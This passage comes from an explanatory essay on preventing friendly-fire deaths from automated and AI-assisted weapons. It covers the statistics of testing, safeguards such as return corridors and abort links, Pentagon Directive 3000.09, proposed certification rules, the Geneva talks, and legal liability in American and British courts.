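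Testers need far fewer trials if they know which situations are likely to cause errors. Suppose that one sortie in 1,000 involves a jet with a dead transponder descending towards a battery, and that the system misreads one in 20 of those jets and no others. The overall error rate is 1 in 20,000, but 60 trials of that situation without an error are enough to rule out a misreading rate of one in 20. This works only for dangers somebody has thought of. Nobody tested Patriot after 100 hours of continuous running because nobody expected crews to run it for so long.

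The trials also have to resemble combat. Shortly after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the General Accounting Office published criticisms of the Navy's Aegis tests, based on interviews from before the shootdown. Threats came only from a predictable area, and other aircraft left the range just before a test began. Crews could work out roughly when and where an attack would come from, and what type it would be. A clean record under those conditions is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a surprise attack with airliners and friendly jets nearby.

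### Simulations, updates and a smaller test office

Developers can run 60,000 simulated engagements overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage with real aircraft. The results put an upper limit on the error rate in the simulation, but the rate in battle may differ. For example, interference between neighbouring Patriot radars may have produced false tracks in 2003, and a simulation that omits this interference will not reproduce them. Testers therefore need to compare the simulation with live trials, especially in unusual conditions, where the two are most likely to differ.

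Earlier test results become less reliable when an enemy looks for the system's mistakes. Suppose a recognition model mislabels one friendly vehicle in 20,000 under ordinary conditions. If the enemy learns that a certain pattern of smoke causes the error, it can create that smoke whenever a friendly column passes. The average error rate from testing is then a poor predictor of the error rate in combat.

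Updates raise a similar problem. A developer who releases a new version every month would need 2,000 failure-free trials a day to repeat the 60,000-trial test each time. If the change is small, old results still provide some evidence about the new version. Developers can also rerun stored sensor recordings to see whether the new version makes mistakes that the old one did not, but the recordings won't include disguises adopted after they were made.

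The introduction to *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, describes live testing across all combat scenarios as "simply not feasible" and calls for continuous checks on simulations. It also calls for sustained investment in test facilities that can imitate enemies with AI, and for more attention to operators' workload, fatigue and frustration as the armed forces use more AI. These are priorities, not findings about a particular weapon's performance. The office notes that surveys are often the only way to study workload and frustration. Testers have reason to watch what operators do as well, because the aviators in the Army's aeromedical study used automation in ways their stated trust did not predict.

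DOT&E also wants to reduce or eliminate the divisions between contractors' tests, development tests and operational tests. If this brings soldiers in earlier, it should help with the problem Ding describes. But it would also make the office more dependent on data from companies that want to sell the weapon, and the office has fewer people to check those data. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46, saying it had redundant functions. Halving an independent test office just as weapons become harder to test looks like a poor way to save money, even though some of its work may well have been duplicated elsewhere.

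### Safeguards and what they cost

Because tests can't rule out rare mistakes, commanders also restrict where, when and how a weapon may fire. A return corridor, where air defences treat aircraft as friendly, protects a jet with a failed transponder only if the pilot can reach the corridor. A 60-kilometre detour takes four minutes at 250 metres a second, and the pilot may not have enough fuel for it. Planners also need to consider where the air-defence batteries are, which they failed to do for the Tornado.

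A no-fire area works better for soldiers on foot than for vehicles. If the last position report is ten minutes old, a patrol walking at five kilometres an hour could be up to 830 metres away, so the protected circle has to cover about two square kilometres. A vehicle moving at 36 kilometres an hour would need a circle of about 113 square kilometres, and a commander could hardly stop all fire across an area that large. The circle also protects any enemy soldiers inside it.

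Limits on time and distance matter most for drones that search for targets without an operator. If the nearest friendly vehicles are three kilometres from the search area and could start moving towards it at 36 kilometres an hour, the drone should stop searching within five minutes, though it may not find anything in that time. The boundary of the search area also has to allow for navigation errors. A drone that drifts by 2 percent of the distance it has flown will be 400 metres off after 20 kilometres, so its programmed boundary should be at least that far from friendly trenches. When time runs out, the drone needs to land or destroy itself somewhere safe.

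Hold-fire status forbids a unit to shoot except in self-defence or on a direct order. The Air Force's even stricter restriction on Patriot in 2003 showed how much such limits can reduce protection. A commander can limit the reduction by ordering hold-fire only while friendly aircraft are landing. If jets land for 20 minutes in every two hours, the defences are restricted for a sixth of the time. An enemy who notices the pattern can attack during the landings, as investigators thought the attackers at Tower 22 might have done.

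An abort link lets an operator cancel an attack after launch. It helps only if somebody notices the mistake during the weapon's flight, which may last only a few seconds, and if the signal gets through. Designers also have to decide what a missile does when it loses the link. If it destroys itself, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, but if it carries on, the operator can't cancel the attack when the link is jammed.

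Requiring a second person to confirm a target prevents more mistakes but also blocks more shots at real enemies. If two independent people must agree, wrongful approvals can fall from 10 percent to 1 percent. But if each person also wrongly rejects 5 percent of enemy targets, wrongful rejections rise to almost 10 percent. The check also takes time, and it adds almost no protection when both people read the same label.

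For air defences, the most sensible choice is probably a combination of safeguards that changes with the situation, such as a corridor at all times and a brief hold on firing while aircraft land. Operators have fewer options with a drone that has no communications link, because they can set limits before launch but cannot order it to hold fire or abort afterwards.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09. Its definition of an unintended engagement covers friendly soldiers without naming them. Developers must reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive says this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so a program office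 can meet the wording with either 1,000 or 60,000 trials free of unintended engagements.

More specific rules require a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input. Its controls must show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Patriot's controls in 2003 would probably have failed that requirement, because an order to make launchers ready could also fire them. After the initial operational tests, developers must check that software changes have not weakened critical safety features and watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests.

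Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. But many of the systems that have hurt friendly forces would not need this review. The directive exempts weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. Patriot and Phalanx appear to fit that description. The exemption is understandable because these weapons protect many lives and have long been in use, but they also account for most of the documented deaths. They must still meet the testing and design requirements.

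The directive doesn't apply to unarmed vehicles either, so it would not have covered the unarmed drone boats in the 2025 accidents. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases.

These details come from the directive's January 2023 version. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued it. Yearly reviews make sense for technology that changes this quickly, but the update could weaken the tests, because the memorandum's stated aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid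 deployment".

A week after the memorandum, the US senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire against American troops. Gallego (2026) also warned that an enemy has a reason to trick a hastily fielded American system into killing an ally's soldiers or civilians, because the ally may then close its bases to American forces. He gives no example of an enemy trying this, but the incentive is real, so testers should look for ways to make a weapon attack friends as well as ways to make it miss enemies.

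Congress may also write its own rules. A Senate panel approved some in the summer of 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval does not make them law.

### Certificates and a five-second rule

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked Congress to require certification of military AI before the Pentagon awards a contract. Developers would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability. They would also supply a "model card" listing the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which the system works, its known failures and its unsuitable uses.

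ARI uses Maven as an example of what such a card might reveal. Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on data from Afghanistan, and it proved of little use when Americans tried to use it to watch refugees in Ukraine in 2022. Its developers had to add satellite images of Ukraine. A card that listed the training locations would have warned users of this weakness.

The card is a good idea, and it would protect soldiers better if it also had to include how often the system mistakes friendly and allied equipment for the enemy's. The timing is more doubtful, because a certificate issued before the contract describes software that soldiers may hardly have used and that developers will change many times afterwards. If the certificate fixes the design too early, it could reinforce the waterfall method that Ding blames. Congress could avoid this by requiring a new card with every major version.

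ARI also proposes giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. The group bases the figure partly on research into how quickly drivers grasp a traffic situation. In its reading, people understand very little in under three seconds and gain little more after about seven.

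This rule would have done little to protect the airmen who died in 2003. ARI uses Hawley's figure of less than ten seconds for the Tornado, and even that could be longer than the proposed minimum. The exemption would also probably cover Patriot, with good reason, because a missile as fast as a Scud travels more than eight kilometres in five seconds. The rule makes more sense for a drone attacking a slow or stationary target, where a short delay does little harm and an operator with a video link might recognise a friendly vehicle.

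### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of experts has worked on a draft text, but governments disagree about whether the rules should be binding. The law of war mainly protects civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight, and it barely covers a force's accidental killing of its own soldiers. Friendly troops could still benefit indirectly if the Geneva text limits how long and how far a weapon may search for targets, or requires a way to stop it.

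### Who answers for the dead

Official blame tends to fall on the people at the controls. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page American report on the Vincennes, and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers and kept the same contractor to redesign the controls.

Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, ask how courts should judge a person who acts together with a machine. They suggest considering what the person knew, what alternatives there were and how free the person was to choose between them. In one of their invented cases, a destroyer's automated defences assess an approaching allied fighter as harmless, but the captain thinks it is attacking and shoots it down. In another, an enemy hacks a patrol's armed robot so that it gives false warnings, and a soldier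 who believes them kills a comrade.

By those tests the captain is more to blame, because the captain rejected the correct assessment, while the soldier had false information and perhaps a second to act. A criminal conviction usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, so it would be hard to convict the soldier, and probably also the crew that shot down the Tornado. In a civil claim, a family may only have to show that someone's carelessness caused the death. This also makes it easier to question decisions made years before the shot.

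American families can rarely sue over a friendly-fire death. In *Feres v. United States* (1950), the US Supreme Court barred service members from suing the government over injuries that arise from their service. Contractors have strong protection too. After an American Maverick missile killed Marines in their vehicle in 1991, relatives sued the missile's maker, Hughes Aircraft, alleging a manufacturing defect. A federal court in California dismissed the case, *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft*, without a trial in 1993. Families may receive military death benefits, but these don't establish who was at fault.

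British law is more open to negligence claims over friendly fire. On 25 March 2003, near Basra, the crew of a British Challenger 2 tank mistook hot spots in a thermal sight for the enemy and fired at another Challenger 2, killing Corporal Stephen Allbutt and Trooper David Clarke and seriously injuring two other soldiers. Allbutt's widow and the two survivors sued the Ministry of Defence for negligence. They argued that the ministry should have fitted the tanks with devices that automatically confirm whether a vehicle is friendly, and with equipment that shows a crew exactly where it is and which way it is looking. They also argued that the ministry had given soldiers too little training in recognising vehicles.

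The ministry relied on combat immunity, a rule that protects the armed forces from negligence claims over what they do in battle. In *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court voted four to three to let the claims proceed towards trial. The majority held that the immunity should be narrow and did not automatically cover decisions about equipment and training made far from the fighting. They also warned courts not to impose duties that would be unrealistic or excessively burdensome in war. Lord Mance, dissenting, feared that the ruling would bring the conduct of war into the courts.

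The judges did not decide whether the ministry had been negligent or whether the missing equipment would have saved the two men. To win at trial, the claimants would still have had to show that suitable devices were available at reasonable cost and would have prevented the shot.

The same reasoning could apply to AI. A British family might claim that the ministry had bought recognition software without testing it on British vehicles, or had failed to fit an available system that would have warned the gunner. Either decision would have come long before the battle, so combat immunity would be less likely to block the claim. But the family would need the test results, the training data and the record of what the software detected, and the ministry might refuse to release them on security grounds.
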